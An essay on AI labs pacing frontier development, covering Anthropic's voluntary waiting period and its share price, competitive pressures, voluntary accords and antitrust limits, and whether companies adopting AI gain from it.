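Anthropic's new waiting period is better evidence of how long its leaders think they can hold back. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model in research on its successors. Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article for investors, reports that he wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic now waits voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO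 delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the company calls its own wait an experiment, so the wait may get longer. Competition is still the most natural explanation for the difference.

### What the delay cost

Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, which added about $190 billion to the company's value. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, at $83 each.

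The rise does not show that investors liked the delay. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists other reasons to buy that day, including reports of an Anthropic discovery about encryption, rumours of strong November sales, and the addition of the shares to a set of global stock indexes. The price had also fallen to $73.85 five days earlier, so some buyers probably thought the shares were cheap. 정 (2026) reports in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose by 7.4 percent on the same day. Investors may have thought that Google would gain from Anthropic's delay, or they may just have been buying technology shares. Still, it seems unlikely that they expected a six-week delay to do Anthropic serious harm.

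Anthropic could also withstand the delay better than most companies. Its sales were about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 percent more than in the second, and all came from models it had already trained. It was like the owner with the worse stock system whose sales still grow every year. A smaller laboratory with one ageing model might not survive the same delay.

It is too early to say whether rivals gained from Anthropic's delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. But Google must have begun training these models before the delay, so the delay can't explain their success. Any effect will appear when Anthropic's next model arrives, at least six weeks late, in 2027.

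In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure, and the claim is not independent evidence because it supports OpenAI's argument for shared standards. The claim does fit what Altman said before the pause. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he expected a loss but thought it worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

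### Whether caution can pay

Altman's reason suggests that a company can gain something by holding back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", on this idea. AI companies compete for researchers as well as customers. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

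In Mau's imaginary society, the estates treated workers better because they competed for workers rather than customers. Amodei similarly thinks that competition can favour caution if caution attracts scarce recruits. But his evidence comes from his own recruiting, and a candidate who wants the job has reason to praise whatever the company is proud of. Thezvi makes this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that a company that races to the front to set an example also makes everyone else race faster.

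Recruits are also limited in what they can reward, because they can see that a company publishes its risk reports but not whether it cut corners in training. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit face the same difficulty. According to thezvi, the companies have not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. Competition therefore seems to weaken even outside evaluation that would not slow the companies down.

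Amodei does not claim that the Race to the Top is enough, and he writes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further, arguing that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. He observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. The sale went ahead two months later and raised about $81 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the November announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, who had once been the company's closest allies. Anthropic may have slowed down partly to win them back, which would be a competitive reason for restraint that a company without such allies would not have.

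### Whether any agreement binds

An agreement to slow AI development briefly looked possible in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. One of them, Elon Musk, said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse, but companies could still use their secret models to build better ones.

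By early December none of this had become an obligation. The closest thing was a voluntary accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed at the White House in late September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines they set on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and their boards "will aim" to review compliance by the same day. The deadlines concern how companies monitor their models, and none limits how fast a company may build the next one.

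Companies that tried to agree on a limit would also run a legal risk, since competition law generally forbids rivals to restrict output together. In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advised AI labs on reducing this risk. Amodei had written in September that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

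Amodei now wants a law, as the potteries did in 1863 when they asked Parliament to limit working hours. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that his proposal includes mandatory testing and a power to block models that become more capable without becoming safer. The potteries' law covered every competitor that mattered to them, but an American law would not cover Chinese laboratories. Amodei estimates that these are no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave most of that lead intact the first time. The risk would be greater if every new model had to wait and Chinese companies faced no such delays.

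Another problem, according to OpenAI, is that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It has started to publish a measure of how well its models predict text, which it regards as a rough equivalent of intelligence, and hopes that others will accept the measure as a basis for common limits. This could matter even without a law, because a laboratory that can't see its rivals' progress may rush to match advances they have not made, just as American politicians once built missiles to close a gap that did not exist.

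### Companies that buy AI

Most companies use AI rather than develop it, and for them the question is whether they can adopt it slowly without falling behind. McKinsey's survey of August 2026 found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The profit question covered more than agents, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

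The capitalists in Marx's example ended up with no extra profit, because falling prices passed the gain to their customers. If AI works the same way, companies could be right to adopt it and still see no extra profit. The gains may also take years to arrive, as they did with electric motors.

If customers were getting the benefit, they should be getting more or cheaper products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found little sign of this in software in September 2026. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Some of the extra work may have improved quality in ways that downloads don't measure. But a company that measured output in lines of code would conclude that it had nearly tripled, even if its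 customers noticed almost no change.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, thinks that when managers see AI produce plausible work quickly, they often wrongly infer that it has replaced the skill behind the work, and they hire fewer people. The harm appears later, when nobody has the experience to check the output or repair an old system. Rohde synthesizes other people's research and presents no new data, but one experiment he cites shows how easily people misjudge the benefit. In 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools on their own large projects, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may be gone, but the misjudgement is more likely to have lasted because it comes from how people estimate their own speed.

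Rohde also describes pressure from outside the company. Consultants compare firms with their peers, and managers want to move before a competitor does. The managers could be responding reasonably to a real threat, or they could be copying other firms, which can spread a practice that gives nobody an advantage. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a survey, since a manager who fears a rival and one who follows a fashion would both say that the company has to keep up.

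A wish for control is the hardest motive to detect. He and co-authors reported in July 2026 on a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output. Its managers might have believed that AI made this possible, feared that a rival would do it first, or wanted a reason to set a faster pace, and the order would look the same in each case. Noble's argument that GE's managers wanted control relied on an engineer who told him so some thirty years later, and few managers would say it in a survey now. Rohde points out that wages are among a company's most visible costs, so cutting them improves its results at once, which gives managers a reason to replace people even if they don't particularly want to control them.

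Each motive would lead to a different outcome. If managers only overestimated AI, adoption should slow as disappointing results accumulate. If they wanted control, use of the tools should continue even where output falls, especially where workers are well organised. If rivals force them to adopt, the 60 percent of large companies that were not yet scaling up agents in 2026 should lose sales to the 40 percent that were. One year of survey answers is too little to test any of this, which would take several more years of sales figures for both groups.
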